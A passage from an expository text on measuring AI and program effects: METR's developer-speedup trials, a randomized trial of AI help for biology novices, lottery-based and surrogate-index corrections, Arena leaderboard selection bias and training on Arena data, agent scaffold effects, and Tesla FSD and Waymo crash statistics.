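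METR began repeating the trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It paid 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, $50 an hour to work on more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results METR (2026) published for both trials. A plus sign means tasks took longer with AI, and a minus sign means they took less time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
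| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% (slower) | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% (faster) | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% (faster) | −15% to +9% |

In the repeat, the original group's estimate changed from a slowdown to an 18% speedup, though both of the later intervals include zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged", apparently treating the 18% as a second slowdown.

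METR considers the later figures unreliable. More developers than before were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, so those who expected the most from AI tended not to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

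Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three, for an overall saving of 21.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it will estimate a saving of 5%, even though the remaining seven were properly randomized.

Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran AI agents while doing something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The lower pay probably also discouraged people from taking part.

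METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) still describes the acceleration from newer models as material. Given how the developers chose their tasks, it is reasonable to infer a speedup, but the trial provides "very weak evidence" of its size, as METR acknowledges.

Randomizing developers instead of tasks would have removed the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But it would have made people who dislike working without AI even less likely to join, and it has less statistical power. In a pilot, METR instead had everyone work on the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to work. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus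 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

Participants in this design cannot withhold tasks, and nobody has to work without AI. But the comparison is now with an older model, so the 1.8 does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also comes from one task the researchers picked, and the advantage of a newer model may be quite different on other work.

METR has also assessed how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, using the company's internal evidence instead of a trial. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outside readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

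### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by controlling both the tasks and access to AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) to test whether AI models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. The models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests.

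The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked without human guidance. All first had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI models blocked.

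The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, molecular cloning and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit, but it could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI more than tripled the rate, to above 20%.

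The secondary results suggest some benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the controls. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5.9% of the time. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A model that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this model after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

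Dropout was a smaller problem here than in the JTPA trial. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with AI and 12 without. The main analysis kept them in their assigned groups and counted them as not finishing. Without them, the gap in growing cells widens to 80% against 62.5% and becomes statistically significant, but this excludes people based on attendance, which AI access could have affected. Four people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

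Between the second week and the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Neither group could see how it would have done in the other condition. The trial tested only models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help beginners more.

### Correcting cheap measures with a few experiments

Trials like these cost too much to run for every center, school or AI tool. Evaluators can instead use a few trials to estimate how wrong a cheaper measure tends to be, then correct that measure elsewhere, much as they can correct an automated grader with a sample of human labels.

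Surveys are one such cheap measure. In early 2026 METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools helped them. The median worker reported working three times as fast, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had checked such reports in its first trial, where developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

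Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time on a task. Subtracting 40 percentage points leaves 27%, or about 1.4 times as fast. But this correction assumes that the workers surveyed in 2026 misjudged AI's effect by the same amount as 16 open-source developers did a year earlier, with weaker tools. METR does not make this correction, and says the size of the error in surveys is difficult to determine.

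With experiments at many providers, evaluators can estimate the forecast bias in ratings and correct for it. If the bias is 40%, they multiply each rating's distance from the average by 0.6. The correction cannot add information that the ratings lack. At Job Corps, where ratings showed no positive relationship with impact on earnings, the multiplier would be about zero and every center would receive the same score.

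Angrist, Hull, Pathak and Walters (2017), in *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*, developed a fuller method for schools in Boston, some of which have more applicants than places and admit students by lottery. Comparing applicants who win with those who lose gives an experimental estimate of a school's effect, relative to the schools the losers attend. But these estimates are noisy, and schools without lotteries have none. Value-added models give much less noisy estimates for every school, but comparison with the lottery results showed that these estimates were biased.

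The hybrid method uses the lotteries to estimate how large the models' bias usually is, then gives more weight to the source with the smaller likely error. Suppose a value-added model puts a school 0.20 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.10, and a lottery puts it at 0.05, with a typical error of 0.15. If the errors are independent, the weights are proportional to 1 ÷ 0.10² and 1 ÷ 0.15², or 69% and 31%. The combined estimate is 0.15, with a typical error of 0.08. The full method also shrinks estimates toward the average and accounts for differences in the schools that lottery losers attend.

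In Boston, the hybrid estimates were still biased but had smaller errors overall than estimates from value-added models alone. In simulations, officials who acted on ordinary value-added estimates raised students' scores substantially, provided that the models included earlier scores. Acting on the hybrid estimates raised scores further.

The method assumes that winning a lottery affects scores only through the school a student attends, and that a school raises scores as much for lottery applicants as for its other students. For schools without lotteries, it also assumes that the models' bias is similar to their bias at schools with lotteries. This last assumption could fail if unpopular schools enroll many students whose families never made a choice, since those students may differ in ways the data don't record. Using the JTPA trial to correct ratings at the other 600 centers would require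 a similar assumption, that the ratings' bias there resembles the bias at the 16 centers that volunteered for the trial.

### Predicting long-run effects

Experiments can also take too long. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose a way to estimate a program's long-run effect from early results:

1. Take older records that contain both early outcomes, such as employment in each of the first few quarters, and the long-run outcome. Use them to predict the long-run outcome from the early ones.
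2. Apply that prediction to everyone in a new trial, in both the treatment and the control group. Each person's predicted value is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

They tested the method on a welfare-to-work program in California. With employment data from the first year and a half, they could have estimated the program's effect on average employment over nine years with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's.

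JTPA also relied on early outcomes, and in its trial they did not reliably predict impact. The surrogate index has the advantage of a control group, so a center cannot raise its estimated effect by recruiting people with better prospects. But the method also assumes that the program affects the long-run outcome only through the early outcomes in the index, and that those early outcomes predict later ones in the trial just as they did in the older records.

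The first assumption fails if a program sends people on to further study, which lowers their early earnings and raises their later ones. It can also fail because people who find work quickly differ from those who don't. Suppose that in the older records, people who had a job after three months were earning $6,000 a year more at five years than people who didn't. The predicted effect of a program that raises early employment by 5 percentage points would then be $300 a year per person. If half of the $6,000 comes from traits such as reliability, which the program does not change, the true effect is $150.

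New technology can change the relationship between early and later outcomes. If firms that wrote more code used to release more software, an index built on their records would predict that AI agents greatly increase software releases. It would not account for the delays in code review that Chen and Stratton found.

Rewards can also make a surrogate index unreliable. Some JTPA caseworkers urged employers to keep clients on until the three-month check. If officials paid centers according to the index, the same tactic would raise the predicted long-run effect even if the clients lost their jobs the following week.

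## Leaderboards

An AI leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a common test, much as officials compared training centers by their placement rates. One of the best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors to its website type in a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

Unlike JTPA centers, which could choose their trainees, developers on Arena cannot choose their questions, because the site decides which two models answer each one. Developers can still choose which test results to make public and train their models for the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask. On leaderboards for AI agents, a score also depends on the software that runs the model.

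### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a misleading score, because a model that faced weak opponents would win more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single rating R. The probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) ÷ 400)).

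A model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%. Arena's software finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. These ratings can compare two models even if no one has voted on them head to head. For example, if A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, then A's rating is 200 points above C's, and A should beat C 76% of the time.

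Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any of these predictions. Arena's ratings can therefore rank models but, like the adjusted ratings of training centers, cannot show whether any model is useful.

A single rating per model can also be wrong if models are good at different things and the questions change over time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated votes among four models while the questions shifted from one type to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order, because that model's rating still reflected the old questions. LMArena (now Arena) has published rating code that gives extra weight to votes on models with few battles and can adjust for the style of answers. But reweighting cannot replace votes on new questions that a retired model never answered.

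Ratings also contain chance error. For a model with n votes against equally good opponents, the standard error is about 347 ÷ √n points. After 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 12 points on either side of the rating.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Any single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten is almost always too high, and it has an 82% chance of being more than one standard error above the true rating.

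The table shows how far the best score exceeds the true rating on average, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| Equally good variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in Arena points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

This upward error is called the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of variants, so most of it comes from the first ten. Collecting four times as many votes on each variant halves the error.

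### Private testing on Arena

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,900 battles from Arena and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic labs. According to the conference abstract of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which also develops models and competes on Arena.

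To see how much a developer could gain from private testing, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals of these two scores overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. The intervals extended about 21 points on either side of each score, and two identical models measured that imprecisely would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing the better of two such scores, which would add about 6 points on average to the rating of an unchanged model.

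Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer whose variants differed in quality, with an average rating of 1200. In the main text and appendix of the revised paper, the best of 20 variants scores about 50 points above this average. A summary box in the same version gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, a figure apparently left over from an earlier draft.

Arena was also right to object that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the size of the gain. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Singh and colleagues could not check whether real variants differ that much, because they did not have access to the private scores. They did test two variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, but one pair is weak evidence of the usual spread.

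Arena estimates that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 points for 50 equally good variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 in its appendix, using an approximation that is too high for numbers this small. The two sides nearly agree on how much a developer can gain from luck alone. An 11-point advantage raises a model's expected win rate against an equally good model from 50% to only 51.6%. This would hardly matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but it could move a model past several close rivals.

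Arena also argued that the error fades as new votes arrive. Suppose the top-rated of 50 equally good variants has a rating 14 points too high after 3,000 votes. Votes cast after the developer chooses that variant aren't biased by the selection, so 3,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about 7 points, and 9,000 new votes would reduce it to less than 4. If Arena discarded the earlier votes, the excess would disappear immediately, but the new rating would be less precise at first.

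On fairness, Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Even if all developers had the same permission, their scores would not be comparable if one submitted 27 variants and another submitted one.

### Luck and real improvement

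A developer that tests several variants may also find one that really is better. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of t points, and each score has a standard error of s. The best score will then exceed the average variant's true rating by about

k × √(t² + s²),

where k is the number of standard errors in the table above. On average, a share t² ÷ (t² + s²) of this gain is real improvement, and the rest is luck.

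*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives an example in its appendix where t is 20 points and a developer tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula above puts the winner's score about 47 points above the average variant's. About 43 of those points are real improvement and 4 are luck. If the variants are equally good, the gain is only 14 points, and all of it is luck. A large gain from private testing is therefore mostly a sign that the variants differ in quality.

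Singh and colleagues call the whole gain selection bias, and note that some of it would remain even with unlimited votes. But the part that remained would be a true difference in ratings. Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best models.

When a developer tests several variants and releases the winner, the selection is harmless to someone deciding which model to use, as long as that person wants the same things as Arena's voters, because the rating describes the product on offer. But a higher rating doesn't mean the developer has better training methods. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave a weaker family of models several private tests and a stronger family one public entry. The weaker family could finish ahead because its best variant was competing against an ordinary member of the stronger one.

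The advantage may also be specific to Arena. A variant that suits people asking short questions on a public website may be no better for a company's own work, even if its higher Arena rating is real.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the site's rules as of April. Under these rules, Arena marks a score as preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release, and keeps the mark until enough new votes have arrived. Once testing of a public model begins, neither the developer nor Arena can stop it, and Arena publishes the result.

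A developer can have a score listed shortly before release, but it must first confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. This addresses Singh and colleagues' concern that nothing guaranteed the public would get the model that had earned the rating. The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules but omits an earlier provision that let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, when Arena tests a public model.

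New votes reduce the winner's curse, but the rules do not specify how many are needed. Arena said in its 2025 reply that it planned to require 2,000 new votes if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. If Arena pooled these with 3,000 earlier votes, a score that was 14 points too high would still be about 9 points too high.

Developers may still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena's rules include neither measure, so readers cannot tell whether a listed model was its developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

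### Training for the test

Private testing also gives developers data, because Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models to help developers improve them. Singh and colleagues report that testing three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts a developer could collect from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts are useful preparation because some recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

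To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of the same model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of the training data that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. An AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

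| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On Arena's scale, a rise from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would equal a gain of about 200 points. Arena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the experiment did not show that a model could gain this much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings. But that correlation describes models in general, and training on Arena data could raise a model's score with an AI judge more than its score with people. Submitting the three copies to Arena would have tested this directly.

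Even the gain on ArenaHard may be partly real improvement, since training on more Arena data could have made the copies better at answering the kinds of questions people ask there. The flat MMLU scores show that they did not gain academic knowledge, but a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of conversation quality. The experiment provides good evidence that preparation can change a ranking, but much weaker evidence of how many Arena points it adds.

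Keeping test questions secret does not solve this problem, because developers can train models on similar questions, including those in safety benchmarks. Another approach, called train-before-test, is to prepare every model for the task before comparing them. Earlier versions trained each model further on example questions with answers. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces this with a short round of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, were more consistent with each other after this preparation than before.

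We would expect this if some models had practiced more for one of the tests. But consistent rankings can still be wrong, since two related tests could share the same flaw. Preparing every model also changes the comparison, which then measures how well each model can do after practice. That helps a company that plans to train a model on its own task, but someone who will use the model as it comes needs to know how well it does without further training. Outside evaluators can also prepare only the models that the developers allow them to train.

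### Separating the model from its agent software

When an AI model works as an agent, a program called a scaffold or harness gives it tools, controls what information it sees and lets it retry failed steps. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Papers often present smaller gains, of 2 to 4 points, as progress in models.

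Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separated these contributions for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. He used 166 public runs, submitted between October 2023 and September 2026, and fitted the equation

log-odds of solving a task = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty.

The log-odds are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. The pair term captures how well a particular model and scaffold work together, along with differences between runs that the other terms don't explain.

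Across all 166 runs, models accounted for 53% of the variation in agents' ability, scaffolds for 38% and model-scaffold pairs for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a model has run only in its developer's scaffold, and no other model has run in that scaffold, a high score could be due to either the model or the scaffold. The statistical method still divides the credit between them, but the division depends mostly on the method's assumptions.

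Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model had used at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had run at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, while the scaffold's fell to 14% and the pair's to 5%. Only ten models and ten scaffolds were left, so these figures are imprecise, and the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. The result was similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the model's share was 88% and the scaffold's was 8%.

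Scaffolds still matter to a buyer despite these shares. The SWE-bench runs cover three years of rapid progress, so the models differ enormously, which increases their share of the variation. Among the best models of a single month, the scaffold could easily decide the order. A scaffold may also suit one model and not another. With an agent from the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53% of tasks, its best result in the smaller comparison, but GPT-4o solved only 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

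The simplest way to compare models is to run them all in the same scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that any advantage a scaffold gives every model then cancels out. The pair effect remains, since the chosen scaffold may favor one of the models. *MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on medical tasks, runs every model in every scaffold several times. Researchers can then estimate the effects of the model, the scaffold and the pairing, and separate all three from variation between repeated runs.

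Without repeated runs, chance variation can be mistaken for a scaffold effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate from 67% to 40%. But rerunning another model-scaffold combination unchanged moved its score from 73% to 87%. The 27-point drop was also the largest for any of the three models, so the winner's curse probably exaggerates it.

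### Measuring a developer's value added

An evaluator needs to compare a developer's model with a specific alternative to find out what the developer has contributed. Four steps address the main problems.

1. **Name the comparison.** To measure the value of a new training method, compare it with an existing method applied to the same base model, with the same amount of computing power. Run both resulting models in the same agent software.
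2. **Hold the rest fixed.** Give both models the same tasks, tools, time limits and number of retries. If one has had special preparation for the test, give the other the same preparation or use a test that neither has prepared for.
3. **Count every attempt.** Record all the variants that the developer tested, including those it dropped. Give the alternative the same number of attempts, or compare the average variant from each method.
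4. **Re-test the winner.** Run the chosen model and the alternative on new tasks that played no part in the choice.

Suppose a company trains an open-weight model to write software and reports that it solves 60% of 500 tasks. A model trained from the same base with a standard method has a published score of 50%. The company used its own agent software and chose the best of ten variants.

| Comparison | Company's model | Alternative | Lead |
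|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Same agent software | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Same agent software, 500 new tasks | 57% | 54% | 3 points |

The company's agent software accounts for 4 points of its published lead. The 3 points that disappear on the new tasks could come from luck in choosing the best of ten variants or from the company tuning its model to the original tasks. The remaining 3 points are an estimate of what the model adds, with a standard error of about 3 points if the two models' results are independent. Detecting a difference this small reliably would take about 4,360 tasks, by the formula for the size of a trial. Fewer tasks are needed if both models attempt the same ones and tend to succeed or fail together.

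Even this lead comes from comparing the best of ten variants with a single attempt at the alternative. It is the right figure for a customer choosing between the two finished models. Another developer deciding whether to adopt the training method should look at the average of all ten variants, because its own first attempt is unlikely to do as well as the best of ten.

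## Deployment statistics

A deployment statistic measures how an AI system performs in real work, such as how many miles a self-driving car drives between crashes or what share of customers' questions an assistant resolves. Models on a leaderboard all answer much the same questions, but in deployment, users, managers or the system itself select which cases the AI gets, and there are good reasons to give it the ones it handles well.

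Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, is a good example because the company has published a lot of data on it. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver also decides when to switch it on.

### Choosing the comparison

Tesla reports how far its cars travel per major collision, which generally means a crash severe enough to set off an airbag. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the company's North American figures as of February. Active safety features include automatic emergency braking. The last column divides FSD's miles per collision by the figure for each alternative.

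| | Major collisions | Miles driven | Miles per collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| All U.S. vehicles | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 8 times |

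FSD looks 8 times safer than the U.S. average but only 2.4 times safer than manual driving in a Tesla with active safety features. The larger figure also reflects how Teslas and their owners differ from the average vehicle and driver. An owner deciding whether to use FSD already has the car, so the smaller figure is the relevant one. Tesla itself calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid".

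Tesla also publishes separate U.S. averages for highways and other roads, but these are estimates. The federal crash data have no matching breakdown, so Tesla split the national figure using proportions from its own manually driven cars.

### Easier roads

Even within one fleet, FSD and human drivers drive in different conditions. Suppose an assistance system and people driving manually both have 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 0.8 on city streets. Each covers 100 million miles, but owners use the system mainly on highways.

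| | Highway miles | City miles | Highway crashes | City crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 40 million | 60 million | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| System | 90 million | 10 million | 18 | 8 | 26 |

The system seems to cut crashes by 54%, although it is no safer than human drivers on either kind of road. If it crashed 50% more often than they do on both kinds, it would have 39 crashes and would still seem to cut them by 30%.

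The real difference in roads is smaller. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety studies supporting its application for European approval, includes North American data for January to October 2025. The rates count major collisions per million miles, and the manually driven cars have active safety features.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD rate | Manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
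| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Cars using FSD had 382 major collisions. They would have had 969 over the same distance at the overall rate for manual driving, which makes FSD look 2.5 times safer. They would have had 752 at the manual rate for each type of road, which reduces the ratio to 2.0. Easier roads account for 217 of the 587 collisions that FSD seems to have avoided, or more than a third. This is a simple statistical adjustment that uses only one recorded trait, road type.

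A changing mix of roads can also distort trends. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, and that miles per collision fell. If crash rates on highways and other roads had each stayed at their 2025 levels, this shift alone would have raised FSD's overall crash rate by about 7%.

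Chance affects Tesla's European figures more because the company has much less data there. In July 2026, Tesla said FSD was 5.2 times safer than manual driving in Europe, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据*, 2026). By September the figure was 4.1 times, with 12 collisions in 102 million kilometers, according to a Reuters report carried by Webull. With so few collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8.

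### Drivers, conditions and cars

Tesla adjusts for only one feature of the driving environment, road type. It acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as unprotected turns, and that these may affect when drivers switch FSD on. It therefore describes its results as "observational associations" instead of causal estimates. On its public safety page, however, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

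Two of Tesla's other studies do little to fill this gap. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries and reported no collisions caused by the system. But at the North American rate for manual driving, we would expect only 0.4 major collisions over that distance. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, in varied weather and at different times of day. It reports the results as pass rates, which do not show how a human driver would have done.

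In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, lists many ways the groups may differ. He cites reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. Those miles count as manual driving. Owners who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers than other Tesla owners, or live in richer areas with better roads. Comparing each owner's crash rate with FSD on and off would remove the differences between owners, but the human would still tend to be driving in the harder moments.

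The cars differ in age too. Teslas on American roads are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all vehicles, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished. Ten safety researchers told Reuters that this skews the comparison with the U.S. average, because newer cars of most brands have better safety features. The cars within Tesla's own comparison probably differ somewhat in age as well, because its FSD figures in the European application cover only cars with its Hardware 4 computer, while the manual figures apparently include older cars.

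The effect of a car's age is unclear. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims found that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 88% fewer property-damage claims than cars in general and 86% fewer than recent models. For bodily injury, it had 92% and 90% fewer claims. These figures imply that recent models had only about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. In Tesla's fleet, by contrast, old cars without active safety features had 2.6 times as many major collisions per mile as those with them. Those old cars may also have different drivers, and insurance claims and airbag crashes are different outcomes. But the insurance figures suggest that car age explains only a small part of an eightfold difference.

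### Which crashes count

The U.S. average in Tesla's comparison includes crashes that Tesla would not count for its own cars. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, but the federal figure covers crashes after which at least one vehicle had to be towed, and many of those are less severe. When Tesla was claiming that its cars went 10 times farther between crashes than the U.S. average while using FSD or its simpler Autopilot system, Reuters asked Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, to redo the comparison using airbag crashes for both figures. He found that Tesla's cars went about 3 times farther.

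A similar correction to the February figures would put the average American vehicle at about 2 million miles per airbag crash and reduce FSD's advantage from 8 times to about 2.7 times. The average vehicle would then do almost as well as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features, which averages 2.2 million miles. This is surprising, since those Teslas are much newer than the average vehicle. Tesla drivers may be using FSD on easier miles and driving the harder ones themselves, or Tesla's sensors may record crashes that are never reported to the police.

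Mismatched definitions can also make Tesla look worse. By February 2026, its robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles. Fortune (2026) puts this at about 4 times the human rate if Tesla's figure for minor collisions is the baseline, and 8 times if an NHTSA estimate is used instead. Robotaxi companies have to report many small bumps that a private driver would never report to the police.

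Driver takeovers also make Tesla's crash statistic hard to interpret. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of it. If FSD steers toward a barrier, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later, Tesla would not count the crash against FSD. If the driver avoids the crash, the mile counts as a safe one for FSD. The statistic measures FSD together with its human supervisor, so we cannot use it to predict how safe the car would be without one.

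FSD had 382 major collisions in the 2025 data, compared with 752 expected at manual rates on the same types of road. The five-second rule could explain that whole difference only if it excluded nearly one FSD crash for every one that Tesla counted. Tesla could largely settle the question by publishing its results with a 30-second window.

Tesla's automatic reports can also miss the most severe crashes, because the impact may destroy the equipment that sends the data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said this had happened. The problem also affects manual driving, so it matters less for comparisons within Tesla's fleet than for the comparison with the U.S. average.

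In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. They objected to the mismatched crash definitions, the comparison with older cars, the five-second window and the missing reports (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Their letter draws largely on Reuters and Koopman, so it adds more political pressure than new evidence. They also want NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage and the methods behind their safety claims.

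Koopman concludes that Tesla's figures are not useful for judging how safe FSD is in practice, and that a fair comparison might show it to be more dangerous than manual driving. This conclusion is somewhat too strong for the data broken down by road type. For FSD to be more dangerous, manual miles would have to be at least twice as risky as FSD miles on the same type of road, for reasons unrelated to FSD, or Tesla would have to be missing many crashes. Either is possible, given how freely drivers choose when to use FSD. The data make a large increase in crashes unlikely, but they do not establish how many crashes FSD prevents, if any.

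### Waymo's matched benchmarks

Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over on difficult stretches, so the statistics include every mile of a trip. Waymo still chooses which cities and roads to serve, so it compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same cities and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It also weights the human crash rates toward the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

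This matching matters because crash rates differ widely between cities. The benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. An average Phoenix driver would therefore look 71% safer than the San Francisco benchmark, which is the same reduction in injury crashes that Waymo shows in Phoenix against the Phoenix benchmark.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The table shows its crashes per million miles for all five cities combined.

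| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
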